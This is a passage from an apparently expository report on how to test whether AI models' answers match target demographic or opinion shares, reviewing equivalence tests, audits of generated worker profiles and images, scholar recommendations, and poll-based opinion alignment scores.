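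Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* that such a test can provide evidence against the assumption of no difference but never evidence for it. With very large samples, even a negligible difference can be significant. If a model gave 12,200, 3,900, 2,350 and 1,550 answers, its distance from the target would be 0.01, which hardly anyone would object to, yet chi-square would be 8.4, which is significant.

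Unlike a standard significance test, an equivalence test assumes that the gap is too large and checks whether the data rule this out. Tomek and colleagues describe the common version, called two one-sided tests. One test checks whether the data rule out a value above the band's upper limit, and the other checks the same for a value below its lower limit. Passing both at the usual 5 per cent level is the same as having a 90 per cent confidence interval entirely inside the band.

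For the share of women among nurses, with a target of 87 per cent and a band from 82 to 92, there are three possible results:

- The whole interval lies inside the band, and the model passes. With 850 women in 1,000 pictures, the interval runs from about 83 to 87 per cent.
- The whole interval lies outside the band, and the model fails. With 100 women in 100 pictures, it runs from about 97 to 100 per cent.
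- The interval crosses a limit, and the result is unresolved. With 85 women in 100 pictures, it runs from about 79 to 91 per cent.

With 100 pictures, even a model that matches the target can't pass this test. A batch with exactly 87 women has an interval that extends about 5.5 points on each side, which is too wide to pass. With 500 pictures, a model with the right shares would pass about nine times in ten. The tester should do this calculation before starting, to check that the sample is large enough for such a model to pass.

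Applying the two kinds of band to the original 200 answers gives the following results.

| Category | 90% interval, % | Band of ±5 points, % | Result | Band of 0.80 to 1.25 times the target, % | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 69.7 to 79.7 | 55 to 65 | fails | 48 to 75 | unresolved |
| B | 11.3 to 19.6 | 15 to 25 | unresolved | 16 to 25 | unresolved |
| C | 5.0 to 11.2 | 7 to 17 | unresolved | 9.6 to 15 | unresolved |
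| D | 1.2 to 5.0 | 3 to 13 | unresolved | 6.4 to 10 | fails |

The model fails the fixed band because it gives category A too often, and the ratio band because it gives category D too rarely. If the rule requires every category to pass, the tester can declare a pass without correcting for multiple tests, because each extra test only makes passing harder.

The tester can also set one limit on the distance over all categories. Bastian, Dette and Koletzko (2023), in *Testing equivalence of multinomial distributions*, provide a test for this. Earlier methods required a distance that changes smoothly, which total variation doesn't do where a category exactly matches its target. They designed their method to compare two samples, but it also works with a fixed target. The steps are:

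1. Calculate the distance between the observed shares and the target. If it is at or above the limit, the model can't pass.
2. If it is below the limit, find the shares that best fit the data among all those exactly at the limit.
3. Simulate many batches of the same size from those shares, and calculate the distance of each batch from the target.
4. Pass the model if its observed distance is smaller than 95 per cent of the simulated ones.

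Their formula omits the factor of one half, so a total variation limit of 0.10 is 0.20 on their scale. With that limit and the four-category target, a batch of 200 answers would need an observed total variation distance below roughly 0.05 to pass. A perfectly proportional model averages 0.04, so it would fail a substantial minority of tests. With 1,000 answers, the threshold rises to nearly 0.08 and the same model's average falls to about 0.02, so it would almost always pass.

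If the result is unresolved, the tester needs more answers, but shouldn't keep adding a few and retesting until the model passes, because each new test gives an unacceptable model another chance to pass by luck. It is safer to set the size of a second, larger batch in advance and judge the model on that batch alone.

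## Audits of the people, places and things models name

Published audits usually measure a model's answers against one target. Many report enough figures for a reader to check the same answers against a different target, which can change the conclusion.

### Profiles of invented workers

In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) audited profiles of imaginary American workers in 41 occupations, generated by GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium. Newer, better models have since been released. Each request named an occupation "in the United States" and asked for a name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary, motivations and biography. They collected 10,000 profiles per occupation from each model (1,000 from DeepSeek), each in a separate conversation. Each profile gave the worker's gender and ethnicity, so nobody had to label them. The target was proportional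 shares, based on the Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for 2023.

Most of the models gave nearly everyone in an occupation the same gender. In the median occupation, the more common gender made up 100 per cent of the profiles from DeepSeek and Mistral, 99 per cent from GPT-4 and 89 per cent from Gemini. In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the model's majority gender was the minority in the real occupation, and in 20 of those 27 the model made women the majority in a mostly male job. All four models made most chefs women (59 to 100 per cent), although women are 23 per cent of American chefs.

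Women were slightly over-represented on average, but this combines large errors in both directions. Gemini made 78 per cent of engineers women, compared with 15 per cent in the workforce, while the models over-represented men among truck drivers and electricians. The direction also depends on the method. A regression on all four models' results together put women 6.1 points below their real share in a typical occupation, but separate regressions put them above it in three of the four. The audit is therefore strong evidence that the models exaggerate the gender split within occupations, but weak evidence that they favour women or men overall.

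The averages for race were further from the labour figures. Hispanic workers were over-represented by 17 percentage points and Asian workers by 12, while White workers were under-represented by 31 points and Black workers by 9. The gaps were much larger in some occupations. Mistral overstated the Asian share of biologists by 87 points and understated the White share by 84. DeepSeek overstated the Asian share of librarians by 82 points. All four models overstated the Hispanic share of housekeepers, by roughly 48 points, and 99.9 per cent of the housekeepers in Gemini's profiles were Hispanic.

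Part of the gap for White workers comes from a difference in counting. The Bureau also counts Hispanic workers by race, usually as White, but the models gave more than one label to fewer than 1 per cent of profiles. Hispanic workers are over-represented by 17 points, so they must make up at least 17 per cent of the profiles. If all of them also counted as White, the average shortfall of White workers would drop from 31 points to 14 or less. The overlap in the Bureau's figures comes mainly from Hispanic workers, although Van der Linden and colleagues interpret the missing double labels as an erasure of mixed-race people.

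Double counting can't explain much of the nine-point shortfall of Black workers, because relatively few Hispanic workers are Black. In many occupations, nine points is also most of Black workers' real share. GPT-4's profiles included almost no Black workers outside a few jobs such as security guard and bus driver. This result would look worse against a corrective target or a uniform one, since equal shares for four groups would require 25 per cent Black workers.

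Whether a model passes a test of pay depends on the target. In the occupations with usable figures, American men earned a median of $7,592 a year more than women. The median gap was zero for three of the four models, so they pass an equal test of pay but fail a proportional one.

### Pictures of workers

Gupta and Brown's comparison with workforce figures is more recent than Naik and Nushi's 2023 audit, although the four versions of Stable Diffusion that Gupta and Brown tested are also old by now. They covered 20 occupations and used DeepFace to label gender. Even in the ten occupations they classed as historically female, 57.6 per cent of the images showed men.

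Whether the models improved over time depends on the target. Between the oldest version, 1.5, and the newest, 3 Medium, the average distance from an equal split barely changed, from 28.9 to 29.1 points. The average shortfall of women relative to the workforce fell from 27.1 to 20.4 points. The next table applies both targets to some of these images and to Gemini's profiles of engineers.

| Workers shown | Women in the answers, % | Women in the workforce, % | Gap from the workforce, points | Gap from an equal split, points |
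|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers, Gemini 2.5 | 78 | 15 | 63 too many | 28 too many |
| Hair stylists, Stable Diffusion XL | 31 | 92 | 61 too few | 19 too few |
| Nurses, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 58 | 87 | 29 too few | 8 too many |
| Pilots, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 2 | 9 | 7 too few | 48 too few |
| Programmers, GPT-image-1 | 20 | 22 | 2 too few | 30 too few |

For nurses, meeting the two targets would require changes in opposite directions. For pilots, Gupta and Brown describe the newest version as a regression, because 12 to 20 per cent of the pilots in earlier versions were women. But those shares were 3 to 11 points above the workforce figure, so the newest version is about as close to it as the earlier ones. The share of women among the programmers generated by GPT-image-1, an OpenAI model, is very close to the workforce figure, but it is based on only 20 images.

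Some of the labels may be wrong. Only 58 to 65 per cent of the nurses in this audit were labelled as women, whereas the human labellers in the hospital study found no male nurses. The difference may come from the models and prompts, but it may also come from the software. One of the researchers checked 50 of DeepFace's labels and agreed with 48. About three-quarters of all the labels were "man", so the sample probably contained only a dozen or so women, too few to show how often DeepFace labels women as men. The researchers also used a setting that makes DeepFace return a label even when it finds no face. Still, labelling errors can't explain the largest gaps. If DeepFace labelled three in ten women as men, the true share of women among the hair stylists would be about 44 per cent, less than half the workforce figure.

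*Prompting Away Stereotypes?* tested other models, including Grok-2, with only ten images per occupation and prompt. All ten of Grok-2's software engineers were men. A model that drew men and women equally often would produce ten men about once in 1,000 batches, so this is good evidence against an equal split. The evidence against a proportional target is weak, because if 20 per cent of software engineers are women, a proportional model would still draw ten men in about one batch in nine.

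### Recommendations of real scholars

In *Who Gets Recommended?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and GLM-4 for 50 important scholars in each of four areas of artificial intelligence, such as machine learning. They repeated the requests at three times of day. They compiled a reference list of leading scholars from citation counts and their own screening. They then used software to infer gender and race from names, and chi-square tests to compare the models' lists with the reference list.

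None of the tests on gender, race or country was significant, and Tian and colleagues concluded that the models do not favour men, white scholars or scholars from developed countries. They don't report the test statistics and show the shares only in a chart. Their sample could also have missed large differences.

Suppose that ten of the 50 reference scholars in a field were women. A test comparing those 50 names with 50 given by the models would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a bias against women only if the models' true share of women was as low as 2 or 3 per cent. With all four fields combined, or 200 names against 200, the models' share would still have to be as low as 10 per cent, compared with 20 per cent in the reference list. For the same chance of detecting a bias in favour of women, the models' share would have to be about 46 per cent in one field or 32 per cent in all four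 combined. Repeating the requests adds little information if the same famous names keep coming up.

The result for race is even weaker. When Tian and colleagues relabelled the names with two other programs, agreement with the original labels ranged from 0.33 to 0.68 (kappa). Random labelling errors tend to make two lists look more alike than they are. The gender chart shows that men make up most of both the recommendations and the reference list, so a uniform target would have led to the opposite conclusion.

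Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Name Comes Up?*, did find differences by ethnicity and country. They asked six models with downloadable weights to recommend physicists, three times a day for a month, and compared the names with everyone who had published in the American Physical Society's journals. Software again inferred gender and ethnicity from names. The models under-represented scholars with Asian names, the largest group among the published authors, and over-represented those with White names. Scholars based in the United States made up 30 per cent of the published authors but more than half of the recommendations in every task.

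Using everyone who has published as the reference group may explain part of this. Some requests asked for the five or 100 "most influential" physicists, who are not a cross-section of that group. Four of the six models named only men when asked for five. To tell whether that reflects a bias in the models, a tester would need an independent measure of influence to find out how many of the most influential physicists are women. Citation counts are the obvious choice, but they may reflect the same disadvantages the tester wants to detect.

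The whole population of authors is a better reference for requests that don't ask for fame, such as a request for early-career physicists. But the models handled these requests badly, and even the best model matched the requested career stage in only a little over half of cases, early-career and senior requests combined. If a model names famous senior physicists whatever the user asks for, its list will reflect the demographics of an older generation.

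*Unequal Scientific Recognition in the Age of LLMs* (2025) used a much larger sample of 100,000 physicists to test whom models recognise, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models significantly under-recognised women and researchers from Africa, Asia and Latin America, and recognition rose with measures of impact such as citations. A model is unlikely to recommend someone it doesn't recognise, so this could contribute to uneven recommendations. But the test doesn't show whom the models would choose among the people they recognise.

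### One-word answers

Mode collapse also affects answers unrelated to demographics. For *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 language models 96 requests such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Each model received each request eight times, in separate conversations. The answers needed almost no labelling because software could match the words after merging plurals and spelling variants.

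Across all the models, the most common answer in a category made up 63 per cent of the answers on average. "Oak" made up 95 per cent of the answers for trees, "hammer" 95 per cent for tools and "Sahara" 99 per cent for deserts. When asked simply to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46 per cent of the time.

Parikh tested whether the models simply favour common words. If they had drawn from the same set of answers in proportion to each word's frequency in ordinary text, their favourite answers would have averaged 12 per cent instead of 63. The favourite was the most frequent word in the set in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Serendipity" ranked 113th in frequency among the 122 words the models picked. The models' answers are even further from a uniform target, under which each of those 122 words would get less than 1 per cent.

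The 63 per cent figure describes the models as a group, but individual models also repeated themselves, typically giving about two different answers in eight tries. Switching to another model doesn't help much, because the models mostly share the same favourites and even the same second choices. When they named a condiment other than ketchup, it was mustard 91 per cent of the time. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were both more conventional than the median model in the study, so the problem isn't limited to old or small models.

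Word frequency is more useful as an explanation to test than as a target, because people who ask for a tree don't generally want trees in proportion to how often they are written about. People's own answers to the same request are a more natural reference. For 20 of the categories, Parikh used published records of the first answers that American undergraduates gave around 2004. On average, the most common answer in a category made up 36 per cent of the students' first answers and 69 per cent of the models' answers. For fruit, 14 per cent of the students said "orange" first, but 3 of the models' 828 answers were "orange".

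The comparison is only approximate, because the students listed as many examples as they could and the models gave one. Small changes in wording also affect the answers. "Diamond" made up 30 per cent of the models' answers to "Name a gemstone", but 88 per cent when a smaller group of 44 models was asked for "a precious stone", the wording the students had seen.

### Countries

Countries are the main exception to this pattern. When asked to name a country, 66 per cent of the students named the United States. The models named it twice in 820 answers, so the total variation distance between the two sets of answers is at least 0.65. The models' answers are also more spread out, with the most common making up only 31 per cent. A tester who wanted the models to match these students would call this a serious failure, but one with a uniform target would prefer the models' answers, as might anyone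 who thought that users outside the United States deserved a less American default.

Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, compared six models with 100 paid participants in the United States. One of the 30 tasks was to write a paragraph about a successful country. Each model completed it 100 times in 2024, and the researchers grouped the chosen countries by region. Asian countries made up 47 per cent of the participants' choices and between 57 and 100 per cent of each model's. North American countries made up 21 per cent of the participants' choices and African countries 8 per cent. Gemini 1.5 was the only model that chose an African country. All six models differed significantly from the participants.

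Other targets would rank the models differently. Asia has nearly 60 per cent of the world's people, so a model that chose Asian countries 57 per cent of the time would be close to a target based on population. If every country had an equal share, Africa would get more than a quarter of the answers, because it has 54 of the United Nations' 193 members. Neither target fits the request very well, because it asks only for "successful" countries and people disagree about which ones qualify. Regional totals can also hide repetition, since a model that always chose the same Asian country would get the same score as one that chose 20 different ones.

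The models didn't favour Asia in every task. When asked for ten famous Olympic swimmers, they named a smaller share of Asian swimmers than the participants did. The original prompt also asked for each swimmer's country, to make the answers easier to sort. When Arunasalam and colleagues removed that instruction, the models favoured North American swimmers even more. Asking a model to label its own answers can therefore change them, so a user who asks for a worker profile without mentioning ethnicity may get a different mix of people than the study found.

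Arunasalam and colleagues think an assistant should find out what each user wants rather than match the participants' shares. If 60 per cent of people would pay more for an environmentally friendly product, they argue, an assistant shouldn't choose it for a random 60 per cent of its users. This is convincing for purchases and travel, where users have their own preferences, but it doesn't help when someone asks for a successful country and has no particular one in mind.

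### Right shares and stereotyped people

A group can appear in the right share of a model's answers while the model depicts all its members the same way. For example, a model could give Hispanic workers the correct share of all profiles by making every housekeeper and cook Hispanic and hardly anyone in other jobs. Checking each occupation separately would expose this, but it wouldn't expose a stereotype about something the tester didn't record, such as personality.

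Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *The Personality Trap*, tested for links between personality and identity in the people models describe. They gave five models 826 personality questionnaires that GPT-4o had filled in for an earlier study, and asked them to describe the person behind each one. GPT-4o described 29 per cent of these people as non-binary. The researchers then changed the answers to give everyone the highest possible score for "psychoticism", which in this questionnaire largely means disregard for rules and convention rather than mental illness. The non-binary share rose to 89 per cent.

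GPT-4o had evidently linked being non-binary with this trait. A count of the original descriptions would show that 29 per cent is far above any plausible population figure, but reducing that share to match a census would not remove the link. GPT-3.5 did not show the effect, describing fewer than 1 per cent of people as non-binary in both versions.

GPT-4o also described 99 per cent of the people in the original set as White, whereas White workers were under-represented in the profiles from GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model. The two studies used different models and prompts, so their results don't contradict each other. But they show that an audit of one kind of request can't establish whether a company's models over- or under-represent White people in general.

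Amidei and colleagues also cite Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), who found that language models misportray demographic groups and make their members seem more alike than they are. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues asked five models to answer as members of 15 demographic groups. They found that the way the prompt introduced the person's identity significantly changed how the models portrayed marginalised groups.

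A tester can look for flattening by comparing how much the people within each group differ in their jobs, personalities, clothes or life stories. The samples should be the same size for every group, because a smaller sample usually contains less variety even if the model treats all groups alike. Some differences between groups may be accurate, so the tester also needs a reference for these attributes, which official statistics rarely provide for personality or appearance.

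## Audits of the opinions models express

Auditors of models' opinions use polls as their reference, because labour statistics don't cover questions such as whether abortion should be legal. A pollster puts a multiple-choice question to a large sample of people and weights their replies to correct for groups that the sample under-represents. The weighted share of people choosing each option becomes the reference distribution. The auditor puts the same question to the model and measures how far the distribution of its answers is from the reference. The target is therefore proportional shares. Nobody has to label the model's answers, because it chooses from the pollster's list of options.

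### One score from 1,498 questions

Several later audits borrow their score from OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls of Americans. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built it and tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They calculated the score as follows:

1. Add up the weighted answers of all respondents, or of one of 60 groups such as Democrats or widowed people, leaving out refusals.
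2. Show the model the question with lettered options and read the probability of each letter as the next token. Leave out the refusal option and rescale the rest to total 100 per cent.
3. Number the options in order and calculate the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions.
4. Divide by N − 1, the largest distance possible with N options, and subtract the result from 1.
5. Average over all the questions.

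In symbols, with W for the Wasserstein distance and Q for the set of questions,

score = (1/|Q|) Σ [1 − W(model, people) / (N − 1)].

Suppose 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of people choose the four options from "a great deal" to "not at all", and the model's shares are 10, 60, 20 and 10. To match the people, 30 per cent of the model's answers have to move one step, so W is 0.3 and the score is 1 − 0.3/3, or 0.90. The score can mislead because it leaves out refusals. A model that put 90 per cent of its probability on refusing would get its score from the other 10 per cent, so Santurkar and colleagues reported refusals separately.

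In 2023, each of the 60 groups was closer in opinion to the American public as a whole than any of the nine models was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans were from each other on climate change. Base models came closest to people with low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's models trained further on human feedback came closest to liberal, well-educated and high-income people. One of them, text-davinci-003, typically assigned more than 99 per cent probability to one option, so it reflected the most common view among liberals and moderates but not their disagreements. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group usually brought its answers slightly closer to that group's, but it still matched some groups better than others.

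### Comparing models with countries

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to countries. Its dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,203 questions from Pew's international polls and 353 from the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about their beliefs. Its similarity score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

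The one model tested, from Anthropic, gave answers most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries, but its answers sometimes differed widely even from theirs. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy mattered more, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of about 1 per cent, while 41 per cent of people in the United States, 49 per cent in Turkey and 83 per cent in Russia chose it.

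Naming a country in the prompt moved the model's answers towards that country's but could also produce a stereotype. When Durmus and colleagues asked how a Russian would judge sex between unmarried adults, the model assigned 74 per cent to "morally unacceptable" and 0.5 per cent to "morally acceptable". Among real Russians, about 31 per cent called it unacceptable and 42 per cent acceptable. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the model's answers closest to those of people who speak that language.

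More recent models score well on average but still match opinion in some countries much better than in others. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) applied OpinionQA's score to 144 World Values Survey questions and 66 countries and territories. GPT-5, since superseded, had the highest average, 0.86. The paper gives country figures for DeepSeek-R1, which scored 0.90 for the United States and 0.89 for Chile, but 0.79 for both Egypt and Myanmar. For most countries, the average of all countries' answers matched the country's own answers better than DeepSeek-R1's answers did.

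Liu and colleagues asked the models to state percentages, whereas Durmus and colleagues used token probabilities. The 0.86 therefore measures how well GPT-5 describes opinion, and a model can be much better at describing a distribution than at sampling from it. The difference in method may also explain why translation helped in most of Liu and colleagues' tests. The gains were often small. Asking in Chinese raised GPT-5's score for China from 0.83 to 0.86, but asking in German left its score for Germany at 0.88.

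A model's answers don't necessarily match opinion in the country where it was built. DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese company, was not especially close to Chinese opinion. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) compared an American, a Polish and a Chinese model with survey respondents in three countries. The worst match was between the Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, and Chinese respondents. Qwen3-4B was also the smallest of the three, so its size may explain the poor match.

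*Mind the Gap* (Shankar, Vedanta S P and colleagues, 2026) used Pew surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories. They report that GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored about 0.95 on questions that weren't about religion and 0.90 on those that were, and conclude that models represent Asian opinion worst on religion. Their detailed figures don't support this, because GPT-4o-mini did worse on demographic questions (0.89) than on religious ones, and Gemini did very slightly worse on a mixed group of other questions. The 0.95 also matches their figure for questions about politics and government alone, so the gap seems to be between religion and politics, not between religion and everything else.

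Shankar and colleagues also show why a single score isn't enough. Llama 3.2 scored 0.95 for Taiwan, but its Jensen–Shannon figure was 0.88 in English and 0.81 in Chinese, where 1 means no overlap with the public's answers. These results probably cover different questions, since they could hardly both hold for the same ones. Anyone who saw only the 0.95 would think the model represented Taiwan well.

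### How a model without opinions can score well

On OpinionQA, ada, a base model of the smallest size tested, scored highest of the nine models for every income group and every political group. It scored 0.82 for moderates, compared with 0.79 for davinci, a base model 500 times as large. Ada is such a weak model that its high scores are hard to attribute to a better understanding of Americans.

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, in which the US Census Bureau asks people about their sex, education, health insurance and so on. All the models favoured whichever option was labelled A, and small models did so most strongly.

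The researchers then changed the order of the options many times, using every possible order where they could, and averaged the results. The base models' averaged answers were spread almost evenly across the options, whatever the question. Most Americans who are asked whether they gave birth in the past year say no, but a base model's averaged answers split roughly in half. The answers of models with further training varied more from question to question but were not reliably closer to the census figures. GPT-4's answers came closest to the census, but were still nearer to equal shares on 19 of the 25 questions.

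An invented poll about a new road shows how a model's scores are affected when it always picks option A, regardless of the option's content. Among younger people, 30 per cent are strongly for the road, 25 per cent for, 25 per cent against and 20 per cent strongly against. Among older people, the shares are 60, 25, 10 and 5 per cent, in the same order.

| Order of the options | Model's answers | Score for younger people | Score for older people |
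|---|---|---|---|
| "Strongly for" first | All "strongly for" | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| "Strongly against" first | All "strongly against" | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Average over every order | 25 per cent each | 0.95 | 0.70 |

The model's answers seem closer to older people's when the options are in one order and to younger people's when the order is reversed. Averaging over every order removes the preference for A, but the model then looks like an excellent representative of younger people only because their own answers are nearly even. Its score for older people would still be 0.70 if they were as strongly against the road as they are for it here. A model that always answered "for" would agree with most people in both groups, yet it would score only 0.68 and 0.73.

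Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the polls behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA too. The more evenly a group's answers were spread, the closer the models seemed to be to that group. The base models had seemed to represent low-income people, moderates, Protestants and Catholics best, and these people's answers were the most evenly spread among the income, political and religious groups. The models had seemed to represent people aged 65 and over and widowed people poorly, and their answers were the least evenly spread among the age and marital groups.

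Santurkar and colleagues had repeated their test with each question's options in random order, and the ranking of models and groups stayed much the same. That check doesn't answer the objection, because shuffling the options doesn't change how evenly each group's own answers are spread across them.

The census results are weak support for this objection, because census questions ask for facts about the respondent, which a model doesn't have, so evenly spread answers are unsurprising. The opinion poll results are stronger evidence, but the study covers only probabilities read from option letters, in models no newer than Llama 3. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the options, GPT-5's scores for the different countries hardly changed relative to one another (a correlation of 0.997), so order is not a serious problem for its stated percentages. But stated percentages that spread opinion evenly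 would still score well wherever people are divided. A tester can check for this by publishing the score that equal shares would get beside the model's score. If the model doesn't score better than equal shares, its score is no evidence that it represents anyone.

### What matching one question at a time misses

Suppose half of a population supports a carbon tax, half supports a wealth tax, and the same people support both. A model that answers yes to each tax half of the time, independently, matches the population's support for each one. But half of the model's simulated people support only one of the taxes, while no real person does.

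Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, test whether a model preserves such links. They used Phi-3 Mini, a small model, to simulate ten groups, including women, Germans and liberals. In one version, the prompt told the model which group to speak for. The other version, OpinionGPT, had extra training for each group on Reddit posts by its members. They collected 500 answers per group to each of 193 World Values Survey questions and calculated each group's average answer to the 175 questions with ordered options. For every pair of questions, they measured whether groups with a higher average on one also had a higher average on the other. This produced one set of correlations for real people and one for each version of the model.

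They compared the sets by correlating them with each other, so a perfect match would score 1. Two random halves of the real survey scored 0.999, and randomly shuffled data scored about 0. The prompted model scored 0.16 and OpinionGPT 0.09. When they grouped the questions into 12 topics, the prompted model scored 0.24 and OpinionGPT −0.02. Yet OpinionGPT matched the answers to single questions better than the prompted model for eight of the ten groups, so someone using the usual test would have picked the version that did worse on the links between opinions.

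This evidence covers only one small model. The correlations also come from the averages of ten overlapping groups, so they can't show which opinions go together in the same person. Because the model answered each question separately, no simulated person completed the whole survey. Williams and colleagues suggest letting each answer depend on the earlier ones, which would make it possible to test individuals.

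Simulating particular people has not worked well either. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, gave three models the profiles of 100 real respondents, including their sex, education and religion. On questions about gender and politics, the models picked the person's actual answer between 29 and 42 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the method. Yu and colleagues describe the overall results as slightly above random. For half the questions, the models produced arguments for only one side, whatever the profile.

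A model can also get the links between groups and opinions wrong within a single question. da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, propose three measures to detect this:

- Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between the model's answers for a group and that group's real answers.
- Adaptability compares how far apart the groups are in the model's answers and in the survey. They take the median distance between pairs of groups in each and divide the smaller median by the larger.
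- Structure is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances, with negative values counted as 0. It is high if the pairs of groups that are furthest apart in the survey are also furthest apart in the model's answers.

The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so it is zero if any of them is zero. In the invented example below, 20 per cent of group A, 50 per cent of group B and 80 per cent of group C support a policy. Every model's answers show the correct overall support of 50 per cent.

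| Model's support in A, B and C, % | Accuracy | Adaptability | Structure | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 50, 50 (no differences) | 0.80 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 5, 50, 95 (exaggerated) | 0.90 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.84 |
| 50, 20, 80 (A and B swapped) | 0.80 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 80, 50, 20 (A and C swapped) | 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 0.84 |

The last row shows a weakness in the score. Structure depends only on the distances between groups, so a model that swaps the policy's strongest supporters and strongest opponents still gets the maximum structure score. It gets the same overall score as a model that only exaggerates the real differences. A tester should therefore report the three parts separately and check the direction of the largest differences.

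Da Silva and colleagues used World Values Survey answers about happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust, and divided the respondents into as many as 687 groups by country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. They tested six models with downloadable weights, each in three versions (as released, adapted to German opinion, and adapted to Mexican opinion). They also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and an older model, Mixtral. Across combinations of model version, question and method of collecting answers, median accuracy was 0.83 but median structure was 0.06. Structure was the lowest of the three parts in 159 of the 164 combinations.

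Too little difference between groups does not fully explain the models' poor results. Nine of the 52 combinations with unadapted models showed larger differences between groups than the survey did, but structure exceeded 0.1 in only one of those nine. The survey may account for some of the poor results, because dividing respondents into hundreds of groups creates chance differences that no model could predict.

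The researchers also scored a baseline that gave every group the average of all the groups' answers. Its accuracy was between 0.85 and 0.92, depending on the question, and it equalled or beat the models in 157 of the 164 combinations. GPT-5's 0.86 comes from other questions and compares whole countries, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But the baseline shows that a score that high is possible without knowing how groups differ.

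### Whether an assistant should reproduce opinion shares

A researcher who uses a model to try out a survey needs it to reproduce people's answers, including the unpopular and mistaken ones, and attribute them to the right groups, so a poor match is a fault. It is much less clear that an assistant's answers to a user should match a poll.

In transcripts that Durmus and colleagues published, they asked the model directly about sex between unmarried adults. It chose "depends on the situation" and added that it had no personal moral beliefs. This lowers its similarity to Americans, about 31 per cent of whom call such sex unacceptable, but it is a defensible reply to a user. When they asked how a Russian would answer, the model misinformed the user about Russians by saying "morally unacceptable" and explaining that Russians tend to be conservative.

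People who favour matching a model's answers to the spread of human opinion worry about influence. Durmus and colleagues warn that a model which over-represents some opinions could promote dominant worldviews and make people's beliefs more alike. An assistant that leans the same way in millions of conversations reaches more people than any single adviser could, and answering in proportion to opinion would prevent all its answers from favouring one side. Liu and colleagues point out that no model can match every country at once. They treat the average of human opinion as the ideal, though they call this a hypothesis.

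Santurkar and colleagues call OpinionQA a probe and not "a benchmark that should be indiscriminately optimized", because a model that matched the public perfectly would also copy its prejudices. Durmus and colleagues are concerned about influence but decline to say what level of representation would be ideal. A model that matched the public's distribution of opinions would also give each user only one opinion, chosen at random.

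An assistant can avoid this by reporting the shares. If it tells a user that 41 per cent of Americans and 83 per cent of Russians put a strong economy ahead of a good democracy, the user learns about both sides and can ask for the arguments. This tells each user more than a randomly drawn opinion would, and it helps keep one view from crowding out the rest. Models' own estimates of these shares are still too unreliable, so the assistant should look up the poll and give its date and country.

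A model can't simply report what people think when it has to act on a judgement, for example when it decides whether a comment is offensive or which facts belong in a summary. Its influence is most worrying in these cases because the user may not notice that it has taken a side. Choosing the judgement at random in proportion to public opinion would be a strange remedy, since two identical comments could get different verdicts. A published standard that people can challenge seems fairer.

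A multiple-choice score is therefore weak evidence of how an assistant answers users. Santurkar and colleagues leave open whether the leanings they measured also appear in conversation. To find out, a tester has to collect full answers to the questions users ask, check whether the answers favour one side, and compare any shares of opinion stated in them with the polls.

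## Bringing a model's answers closer to the target

The most reliable way to produce target shares is to have ordinary software draw the category at random, using those shares, and include it in the request to the model. Other methods change the prompt, retrain the model, steer it while it generates, or correct its estimates afterwards. Some of these only make the answers more varied, which can move the answers further from the target.

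### Drawing the category outside the model

If the target for nurses is 87 per cent women and 13 per cent men, the software generates a random number between 0 and 1 for each request. It asks the model for a female nurse if the number is below 0.87 and for a male nurse otherwise. The model then only has to follow a definite instruction, which GPT-4o did perfectly when Jang and colleagues told it always to give the same number.

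If the model follows the instruction, the probability that an answer falls into a category equals that category's target share. The shares in a batch of answers can still differ from the target by chance, but the software can prevent this by using quotas, asking for a woman in 87 of every hundred requests and a man in the other 13.

The method works only with a target, which is a list of categories and a share for each. Nobody has such a list for "suggest a story idea". For "a doctor", someone first has to decide, for example, whether to match current physicians or new medical students. Standard functions for random choice give every option the same chance unless the programmer specifies otherwise, so a programmer who skips this decision gets equal shares by default.

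### Adding demographic words to the prompt

Image models usually receive the category as extra words in the prompt. In 2022, OpenAI began automatically diversifying DALL-E's pictures of people. Nizam and Davis use quotas instead. Their software multiplies the number of pictures by each group's target share, rounds the result and writes that many prompts for the group.

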